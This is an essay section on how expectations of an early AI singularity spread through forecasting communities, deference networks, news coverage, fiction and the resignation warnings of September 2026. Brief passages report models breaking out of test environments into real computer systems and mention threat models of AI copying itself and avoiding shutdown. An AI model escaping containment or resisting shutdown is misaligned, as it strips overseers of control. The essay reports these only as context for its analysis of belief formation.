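*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a simple economic model of how sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and so stop adding their own evidence.

Suppose people take turns saying whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and each starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. They hear the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. When the evidence balances exactly, they go with their own private evidence.

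The first person can only follow her own evidence, so her answer reveals it. The second person also follows his own evidence, whether it agrees with hers or conflicts with it and leaves a tie.

If the first two people both say yes, their answers affect what the third person says. Each piece of evidence for yes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the two answers together put the odds at 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. If the third person's own evidence points to no, the odds fall only to 1.5 to 1, which still favours yes. She therefore says yes whatever her evidence is. The fourth person knows this and learns nothing from her answer, so he is in the same position and also says yes, as does everyone after him.

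The first two people are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Otherwise they disagree, their answers cancel out, and the next two people start again. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 31%

A majority vote among 101 people who each followed their own evidence would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The cascade is wrong much more often because, on average, fewer than four people use their own evidence before the copying starts. An outsider who hears a hundred people agree may be nearly certain that they are right, although their answers justify only 69% confidence.

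A cascade is also fragile. Evidence that is right 80% of the time carries odds of 4 to 1, enough to outweigh the 2.25 to 1 behind the consensus. Someone with such evidence against the consensus would contradict everyone else, and the people who came next would have to reconsider.

Forecasters in these communities usually give probabilities, which alone would prevent a cascade in the model. The third person above would say 77% if her evidence agreed with the first two answers and 60% if it did not, so the fourth person could work out what her evidence was. Members also publish their reasons, often at length, and the AI Futures Project lets readers change the assumptions in its own model. If all 101 people could see one another's evidence, the last would be right as often as the majority vote.

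Sharing reasons helps much less when the reasons have the same origin. Suppose the 101 people get all their evidence from the same three reports, each of which is right 60% of the time. About 35% of the time, most of the reports will be wrong, and so will most of the people. This is slightly worse than the cascade. Even though everyone has read the evidence carefully and nobody has copied anyone, the group knows only what is in the three reports. This is probably a greater danger than blind copying for communities that argue as much as these do.

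### Whom people defer to

Deference means adopting another person's forecast out of trust in their judgement. For *Deference on AI Timelines* (2023), Sam Clarke and colleagues asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whom they deferred to most on the subject. Ninety-one people replied in October 2022. Respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, and each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky came next.

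The large number of respondents who named themselves is some evidence against simple copying. But people often form their own views by reading a few influential documents. One of these was Cotra's long report for Open Philanthropy on how much computing power it might take to train transformative AI. Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, had popularised the report in a series of essays. Someone who deferred to both may have thought they were consulting two people when most of the evidence came from one report.

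Few names come up in the survey responses. The survey can't show how common deference is among effective altruists or rationalists in general, because anyone could answer it and it drew people interested enough in timelines to respond.

A comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how someone can rethink their forecasts independently and still use a well-known forecaster as a reference point. The commenter first said that their median date for superintelligence was closer to Eli Lifland's and their date for a superhuman coder was closer to Kokotajlo's. After looking at their numbers more carefully, they moved to slightly later dates, decided that they were close to Lifland on both automated coding and a more advanced milestone, and admitted that their views were not very stable.

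In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) explains why he moved his forecast to an earlier date. He had already begun to think that enormous changes might be months away, and an interview with Christiano strengthened this view. He wrote that he gave Christiano's words considerable weight because of Christiano's reputation and former post as head of AI safety at a US government institute. It is reasonable to rely on an expert in this way, but anyone who counts Christiano and Häggström as two independent forecasters counts part of Christiano's judgement twice.

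### Arguments that doubters have not met

If arguments spread mainly through these communities, people outside them may doubt an early singularity partly because they have never heard the case for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well AI professionals knew the main ideas of AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. His survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research.

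Many respondents knew little of the field's vocabulary. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the argument, central to the field, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't be right if the remaining 37% knew at least a little about it.) A third were equally unfamiliar with the AI alignment problem, the basic question of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

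Respondents' opinions tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could simply switch off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Others expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent with its own drives. Those who saw AI as a tool were less familiar with safety research and wanted AGI sooner.

Field did not ask for timelines, but two of his statements come close. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

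| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The academics and industry staff gave similar answers on average, much as the professions on the LEAP panel did, while the safety researchers' answers differed. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers Field surveyed came through the Cambridge fellowship where he did this work. Because the figures come from one small circle, they can't represent safety researchers in general.

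The survey also does not show that learning the arguments makes people worry. Someone who finds the idea of a dangerous superintelligence silly has little reason to read about it, so doubt could cause unfamiliarity with the arguments. The safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than the others about standard machine-learning methods. More than three-quarters of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who could not have explained instrumental convergence.

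*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested whether a long discussion would bring believers and doubters closer together, as it should if doubters mainly lacked the arguments. Its 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the risk at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The study did not test whether discussion changes when people expect AGI.

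The institute called the study an adversarial collaboration because opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. They looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On average, learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

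Neither group moved much towards the other's view, so the sceptics' doubts evidently did not come from never having heard a good argument. Both groups gave similar, high probabilities that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The 22 participants were chosen for their strong disagreement, so they are not typical, and someone with no settled view might well change their mind after one evening's conversation. But the result makes it unlikely that better communication alone would end the dispute.

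### From "if" to "when"

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argues that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed what these communities believed. He says rationalists had spent years asking what would happen *if* someone built a superintelligence, but after the release anything seemed possible, and many began to ask what would happen *when* someone built it. Newport suggests they had worried about the danger for so long that they could not help seeing their warnings as confirmed, which made them, in their own minds, potential saviours of humanity.

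Newport was responding to an interview about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares. Newport was astonished that Yudkowsky explained at length in the interview why a superintelligence would be dangerous without explaining how anyone would build one. He compared this to a speaker at a bioethics conference spending an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would first want to know why the speaker thought anyone was about to clone one.

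If Newport is right, timelines in these circles should have shortened mainly after ChatGPT appeared. The evidence on this is mixed. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's companion website, lists the Metaculus community's estimates for the arrival of the first truly general AI. The estimate moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The largest change therefore came before ChatGPT, unless the 2022 estimate dates from the last weeks of that year, after ChatGPT's release.

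Some members of these communities were also asking "when" well before then. Kokotajlo wrote his year-by-year forecast in 2021, and Clarke and colleagues finished surveying people about whom they trusted on timelines a month before ChatGPT's release. Newport may be right about the change in tone, but the published AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed also moved their date for HLMI thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and few of them had spent years warning about superintelligence.

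Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied at length in the comments. He agreed with Newport that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would not lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence would probably not arrive within five years. But he did not think this was a reason to stop talking about it, and he asked Newport which of three things he believed.

If Newport thought superintelligence was impossible, Byrnes would point to human brains, which do things far beyond language models using algorithms nobody has yet discovered. If Newport was sure it was more than twenty years away, Byrnes considered this badly overconfident, because researchers could invent and develop several new approaches in that time. Even prominent critics of language models, such as Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, thought superintelligence plausible within twenty years. And if Newport accepted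 that it might come that soon, Byrnes thought he should expect people to plan for it, as they plan for retirement or climate change.

Byrnes then changed the dinosaur example so that tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, with the optimists expecting success in five years and the supposed sceptics in about fifteen. In that case, Byrnes argued, a conference certainly ought to have a talk about fences.

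Another commenter doubted that the example of the brain proves much, arguing that mind-reading should also be possible in principle, since thoughts are physical, but nobody seems close to achieving it. The commenter also noted that people in the 2010s expected self-driving cars to spread much sooner than they did.

Byrnes gives good reasons to discuss superintelligence, but they mostly don't address Newport's claim about the community's psychology. A person can be right that a danger deserves attention and still have come to believe in it because of the people around him. Byrnes's reply does count against Newport's picture of a uniform faith, because Byrnes works on the dangers of superintelligence and still rejected the early dates of company leaders. Newport's technical argument has held up poorly. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much more than basic demonstrations,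 but by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed direction more than once before its announcement in November 2026. People who merely encouraged one another towards ever earlier dates would probably not have moved back and forth like this. By the end of 2025, its forecasters had moved their dates later than in their original scenario, *AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

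METR published its assessment of Anthropic less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues worked out from it that AI had made progress about 1.7 times faster. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November and a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all six authors thought 2027 likely, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

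They tried several methods of forecasting the superhuman researcher.

| Method | What it relies on | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Extending AI's "research taste" in a straight line | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up in employees' work | Employees' own estimates | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that AI automates | A graph published by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
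| Extending the speed-up in software research for each point on a capability index | The index, with or without employees' estimates | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | The assumption that better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Project's own model | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

"Research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments are worth doing. The six methods in the table give dates within about a year and a half of one another, but several depend on the same recent acceleration, and much of the evidence for it comes from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress proved to be a temporary jump, several of these forecasts would move later together. The paper acknowledges that employees' estimates may be too optimistic and that the simpler methods leave out some ways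 automation could speed up progress further.

Given the size of the surprise, Lifland and colleagues could also have concluded that the measurement was wrong. When an observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the measurement is wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one, and a forecaster with a lot of faith in the old model would have expected the true figure to be closer to that. Lifland and colleagues mostly blamed their model. They had some reason to, because METR had seen internal evidence that they had not, but they published quickly and described their analysis of what went wrong as highly preliminary. Their original scenario, *AI 2027*, had by contrast been too fast for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace,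 later revised to 75%.

The six authors work together, use the same model and name METR's report as the largest single influence on their change of mind, so they are not independent sources. They have not simply adopted one person's number, since their ranges differ, but an outsider should treat their forecast as one careful reading of METR's evidence, not as separate confirmation of it.

The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its estimate for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton. Unlike the AI Futures Project, Sentinel has staff search large numbers of news items for signs of global catastrophe, which a panel of forecasters then discusses and assigns probabilities. It also publishes the spread of its forecasters' answers. In April, for instance, Sempere (2026) reported a 14% chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year, with individual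 answers from 5% to 25%. Publishing the range makes it easy to see when one panelist disagrees with the rest, which a cascade would hide.

Sentinel's method is fairly independent, but its evidence and people are less so. Nuño Sempere, who publishes its reports, used to forecast with Lifland in a small team called Samotsvety. Sentinel's panel very likely considered METR's findings, which had prompted many forecasters to reconsider their dates that month. We would need to know what date Sentinel's forecasters would have given if METR had never visited Anthropic to tell how much Sentinel adds.

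The links also extend to METR. Cotra, whom forum users named most often in 2022, now works there, although she took no part in the assessment. METR began as a project inside the research centre founded by Christiano, whose interview influenced Häggström. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project. Three of the few people whom the forums trusted most before ChatGPT were therefore connected with the report or with the best-known reactions to it. Such connections would also be likely if the forums had been good at recognising expertise.

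When many people change their forecasts within two weeks, they may be responding to the same important news rather than copying one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked why anyone had needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He thought people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. But outsiders had good reason to distrust the companies' claims until someone without a stake had checked them, so careful people would have waited.

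Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. Mowshowitz is well known in the community, and he publicly disagreed with its most prominent forecasters eight days after their announcement, which is hard to reconcile with a cascade.

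Outside these circles, the update had much less effect. The day after it appeared, the blogger wennerberg (2026) wrote in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that very few people beyond a small community took such predictions seriously. He assumed the researchers were sincere but found their manner baffling. One Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, in a tone he thought better suited to a fun fact. People who discuss such numbers every week probably stop noticing how the numbers sound.

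At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the same blogger had asked why activists who fear extinction from AI and activists who oppose data centres have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed, so anyone there who privately found the fear of extinction plausible learned what the others thought of it without hearing any argument about AI.

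## News coverage, famous commentators and fiction

Most people hear about superhuman machines from journalists, famous people and films, rather than from forecasting forums or people who work at frontier laboratories. A careful forecast contains a probability, a definition and usually a condition, but a headline about it may include only the date or the danger.

Journalists were describing computers as minds long before Vinge popularised the word "singularity". *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2018) collects early examples. In 1950 a British newspaper announced Alan Turing's computer under the headline "Electronic brain to be made at Teddington". In 1953 a Canadian newspaper asked whether the Univac 120 really thought, and in 1957 a radio and television magazine ran an article called "Behind the Giant Brains". Professional writers on computing used the same language. In *Giant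 Brains or Machines that Think* (1949), which Scaruffi calls the first book on electronic computing, Edmund Berkeley promised to show how to design "a very simple machine that will think".

These headlines implied that thinking machines already existed, so a reader who believed them had no reason to ask when such machines would arrive. Scaruffi chose his examples to make a point, so they can't show how common the phrase was or how many readers took it literally.

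### Whom journalists quote

In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. It concluded in *An Industry-Led Debate* that the coverage often amplified the industry's self-interested claims. Nearly 60% of articles were tied to a company's product, initiative or announcement, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A product launch is easier to report than an academic's long-standing doubts because it gives reporters a timely story and someone to quote.

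The same researchers argued that British coverage led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could together solve nearly any problem. If a newspaper reports in one week that "AI" can read X-rays, set prices and shortlist job applicants, a reader could easily imagine one machine that does everything, even though these may be three unrelated programs. *What to expect when you're expecting robots* found that British journalists built such expectations through their choice of sources and through comparisons.

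Later studies found less enthusiasm. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. The balance depended heavily on whether an article quoted people with a stake in the product, such as the company selling it or the university team developing it.

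| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Articles that quote developers may be favourable because of their subject rather than their sources. A reporter covering a launch will usually contact the maker first, while one covering a scandal may get no reply from the company. Some journalists also resisted their sources, supplying the criticism themselves in mostly negative articles that quoted only people with a stake in the technology.

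Grand promises were rare in these newspapers, usually limited to a sentence or two attributed to someone from the industry. Disappointment was more common, as in a *New York Times* article on how little had come of IBM's plans for its Watson system. Only five articles mentioned mass unemployment. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and then mostly in criticism. Readers could hardly have come to expect an early singularity from reading these three newspapers that year.

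But the sample ends five months before the release of ChatGPT, and the same newspapers published far more articles about AI in 2023. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* covered one American, one Dutch and one Brazilian newspaper from June 2020 to September 2023, including the first months after the release. It found them more critical than earlier researchers had assumed, despite journalists' fascination with ChatGPT. Business coverage seems to have stayed more favourable. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 Danish articles about AI in companies as positive and 32% as neutral, and advised editors to give more space to AI's limitations and to companies that don't use it.

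All these studies measured tone and sources, which are only loosely related to timelines. A positive article about a bank's chatbot, for example, doesn't forecast AGI. Watters's *Expecting AGI* is more relevant because it examines which expectations about AGI appear in American national newspapers, how often, and how they have changed.

Journalists who want an early date have few people to quote. In December 2024 an article on Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, complained that almost everyone seriously engaging with imminent AGI worked at an AI company, and urged newsrooms to stop dismissing the subject as a marketing stunt. The complaint was exaggerated, since forecasters on Metaculus had been publishing dates for years. But a chief executive is easier to put in a headline than a median forecast, and executives have commercial reasons, already described, to promote early dates.

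### Famous people from other fields

In 2014 several people famous for other things began to warn about superintelligence. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives a chronology. In April the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article on the subject with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In October Elon Musk guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. Hawking then told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (Shermer, *Apocalypse A.I.*). Bill Gates said he was concerned too.

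*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces famous commentators' statements about AI through the press and into government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US between 2014 and 2018. Galanos calls these commentators "expanding experts" because their authority in one field expanded into another where their knowledge was questionable. AI specialists were largely absent from the debate.

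This can happen without anyone deciding that a cosmologist is an authority on AI. An editor prints Hawking's remark because readers know who he is. The next journalist to write about AI cites him because other newspapers did, and an official drafting a report then refers to concern among leading scientists. The process resembles an information cascade, except that it starts with fame instead of private evidence. Russell, a leading AI researcher who took part from the beginning, is an exception to Galanos's description, but far fewer newspaper readers would have recognised his name.

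None of these famous remarks predicted an early singularity. Hawking's remark gave no date, and Gates thought machines would take a few decades to become intelligent enough to worry about. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) contrasted the media excitement with the difficulty the most-cited AI scientists had in saying when HLMI would arrive.

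The warnings mostly spread without the arguments behind them. Musk recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in a tweet that called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", which gave his followers the conclusion but not the reasoning. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni objected to the news coverage and cited his own survey of AI researchers as a refutation of Bostrom. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, pointed out that the book was influential because of its explanation of the danger, which Etzioni had not addressed.

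Sensational coverage may have created doubters as well as believers. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) criticized "The End is Nigh" headlines and articles illustrated with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg from *The Terminator*, arguing that they gave readers a simplified idea of the singularity that was easy to mock. Readers who first encountered the subject this way might well dismiss a more careful version later.

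After ChatGPT, the most prominent warnings came from people who build AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) says the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, in May 2023, brought together many AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month. Galanos's objection applies much less to Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. But knowing how a neural network learns is different from knowing how soon one will transform the economy. *Making AI Inevitable* says political leaders have often deferred to an "AI expert community" in which computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers overlap. A minister who consults this community may not know which kind of expertise a predicted date is based on.

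### What a headline changes

A story can reach millions of people without changing their beliefs. To find out whether it has changed them, researchers have to show the story to some people and not to others, then compare their answers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics.

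The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not changing. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

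Participants still thought present harms more likely than catastrophes, which counts against O'Sullivan's claim that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, the warnings lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction. The third experiment found no such effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open whether the warnings divert funding or regulators' attention. Those decisions depend on institutions, and the experiments tested only individual readers.

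Reading five headlines once is also a poor approximation of real coverage, which people see over years, mixed with other news and their friends' reactions. Repetition could strengthen or weaken the effect.

Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely various outcomes were within the next ten years, which is close to asking for a timeline, but the effects they report for catastrophes concern what AI is capable of, not the ten-year question. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) directly tested whether forecast dates affect people's expectations. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups, each with a different date, read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in professions ranging from software engineering to nursing by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their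 own job and other people's.

People who read a forecast with an earlier date did not expect job losses meaningfully sooner, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), published by Menon's university, UC Merced. When the researchers combined the three groups, reading a forecast raised concern about unemployment, but an earlier date generally did not raise it further. Only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect on worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found it more believable than a claim that AI would replace them within two years.

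A gap of 34 years between two expert forecasts is much larger than any distortion a headline writer is likely to introduce by leaving out a condition. If that gap barely changes the dates readers predict, a single news story probably doesn't change them much either. But the experiment asked about jobs, and someone might expect AGI soon and still expect to keep working because customers prefer people. The researchers also questioned everyone only once, so they couldn't see whether a forecast that readers dismissed in March 2024 seemed more plausible a year later.

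Whether people trust the source may matter more than what they read. *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, a survey of 981 American adults, compared four explanations for people's opinions of AI. Trust predicted those opinions best, ahead of media use and knowledge. The survey can't show causation, but its result is consistent with how far METR's report moved the AI Futures Project's dates.

### What fiction has been shown to do

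Many writers attribute belief in the singularity to science fiction. Scaruffi thinks decades of books and films created "the ideal audience" for it. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* goes further and calls the singularity a belief system based on science fiction. Its best evidence is that Vinge wrote novels and that his 1993 essay cited stories by Greg Bear and Larry Niven.

The essay also points to fiction writers' tendency to skip the part where someone works out how to build an intelligent machine. In Vinge's novella *True Names*, a program grows unnoticed from code that a government project left behind, and in the *Terminator* films the military system Skynet becomes self-aware about 25 days after its makers switch it on. A person who has absorbed many such stories might come to think of superintelligence as something that simply happens once computers are fast enough.

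This is plausible, but the *Popular Science* essay doesn't measure what audiences believe. The shared authorship shows that the idea and the fiction developed together, and Vinge could have put his existing beliefs about computers into his novels. The essay's technical argument is also outdated. It quoted the novelist Ramez Naam as saying that engineers were only building better specialised systems, but a single model can now write poetry, hold a conversation and prove theorems.

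Specialists are often suspicious of fiction too. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which experts complained that Hollywood stories distract the public from what AI can currently do. These are experts' opinions about the public, who were not interviewed for the study.

The measured effects are modest and point in different directions. In surveys, researchers have linked watching science fiction both to reservations about robots and to support for AI. In an experiment with news articles, Obozintsev found that different ways of presenting AI had few effects on people's opinions. Participants mentioned killer robots and threatening computers when answering in their own words, so films evidently supply images that people use to think about AI. Those images may still have little influence on forecasts, since someone can picture the Terminator whenever AI comes up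 and expect nothing like it for a century.

*Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* tested how people react to learning about real social networks where AI agents talk to one another with little human involvement. The effect was again on fear, as learning about the idea made people see AI as more of an existential threat, especially if they used AI heavily.

*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) relates people's exposure to AI in news and entertainment to their numerical estimates of AI development. It describes the two kinds of media as having "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways". Even a strong link could be a selection effect. To show that fiction shortens timelines, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch it and ask for their predicted dates some weeks later.

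### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In seven posts, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also said that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report.

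Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quoted the BBC, which reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI, in the BBC's words, "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%.

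Coxon had therefore described what some colleagues believed, with a date of about 2030 and no probability. Hubinger had given his own probability, for a period that ends in 2036. Journalists and bloggers soon mixed the two:

- CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the probability in the headline but not the period.
- VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, a story for the news site Axios, had neither in the headline.
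- Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) attributed the end-of-decade date to three researchers.
- The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and wrote that Hubinger had put extinction at over 10% "this decade".
- Nine days after the posts, the summary of Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, was that people in the industry thought AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", with no probability at all.

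A 10% chance over ten years is a risk of about 1% a year. The same chance before 2030 is about 3% a year, so paddo's small change of wording roughly tripled the implied annual risk. The reports also left it unclear whether Hubinger's figure was the chance that AI would be able to kill everyone or the chance that it would do so. In a column the next day, *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took it to mean the chance that AI would kill everyone.

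News reports also differed on Coxon's credentials. Fortune's headline said he had spent three years "at the lab", while the article said the three years covered both companies. VandeHei and Allen called him a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. Four months is long enough to see unreleased models, but a reader of the headline would have thought he knew the company much better.

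VandeHei and Allen reported that the posts received 142 million views within two days, and paddo reported 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as for the safety researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. The Associated Press wrote that more than 100 million people had seen the posts overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. On 9 September, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) introduced Axios readers to "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

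VandeHei and Allen noted that Dario Amodei and others had given them similar warnings for years. But a resignation gives reporters a specific event to cover, and this one followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he also published a plan to keep building AI.

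Members of Congress reacted within a day, though several already held the views they expressed. Senator Bernie Sanders had previously proposed banning superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu renewed an existing campaign for an AI "kill switch". Senator Ted Cruz's reaction is better evidence of persuasion, because he had been one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needed guardrails. Even he did not say when he expected superintelligence.

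### Being alarmed and expecting it soon

That October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls can't show how much Coxon's posts contributed to this concern. Opinion of AI was already broadly negative in May, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, although AI was not yet among the twenty issues that mattered most to Americans.

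Neither question asked for a date. People who think AI is developing too fast may have very different concerns, and TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* lists job losses, misinformation and privacy among those in a similar poll. None of these concerns depends on a machine being more intelligent than a person. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and limited knowledge of the technology. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the public's main fears in her surveys were that AI would erode basic human abilities and that nobody could control it.

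Concern about extinction does not require an early median date either, since even a small chance of a very bad outcome is enough to worry a sensible person. Agreement with Hubinger's estimate therefore reveals little about someone's timeline. Suppose one person gives a 15% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and thinks it would kill everyone in four cases out of five, which makes a 12% chance of extinction. Another gives a 90% chance of superintelligence by then but thinks it would be fatal in only one case out of eight, which makes about 11%. Both could agree with Hubinger's estimate, but only the second expects a singularity within ten years.

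People can also expect an early date without alarm, as Kurzweil does. Among the public, people with similar levels of worry give very different dates. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), many respondents thought human-level AI was more than twenty years away but were still substantially concerned about the consequences. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that Americans felt increasingly threatened by AI between 2021 and 2023. But their median guess in 2023, excluding those who answered "never", was that AGI was two years away.

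## Religious parallels and the wish to live to see it

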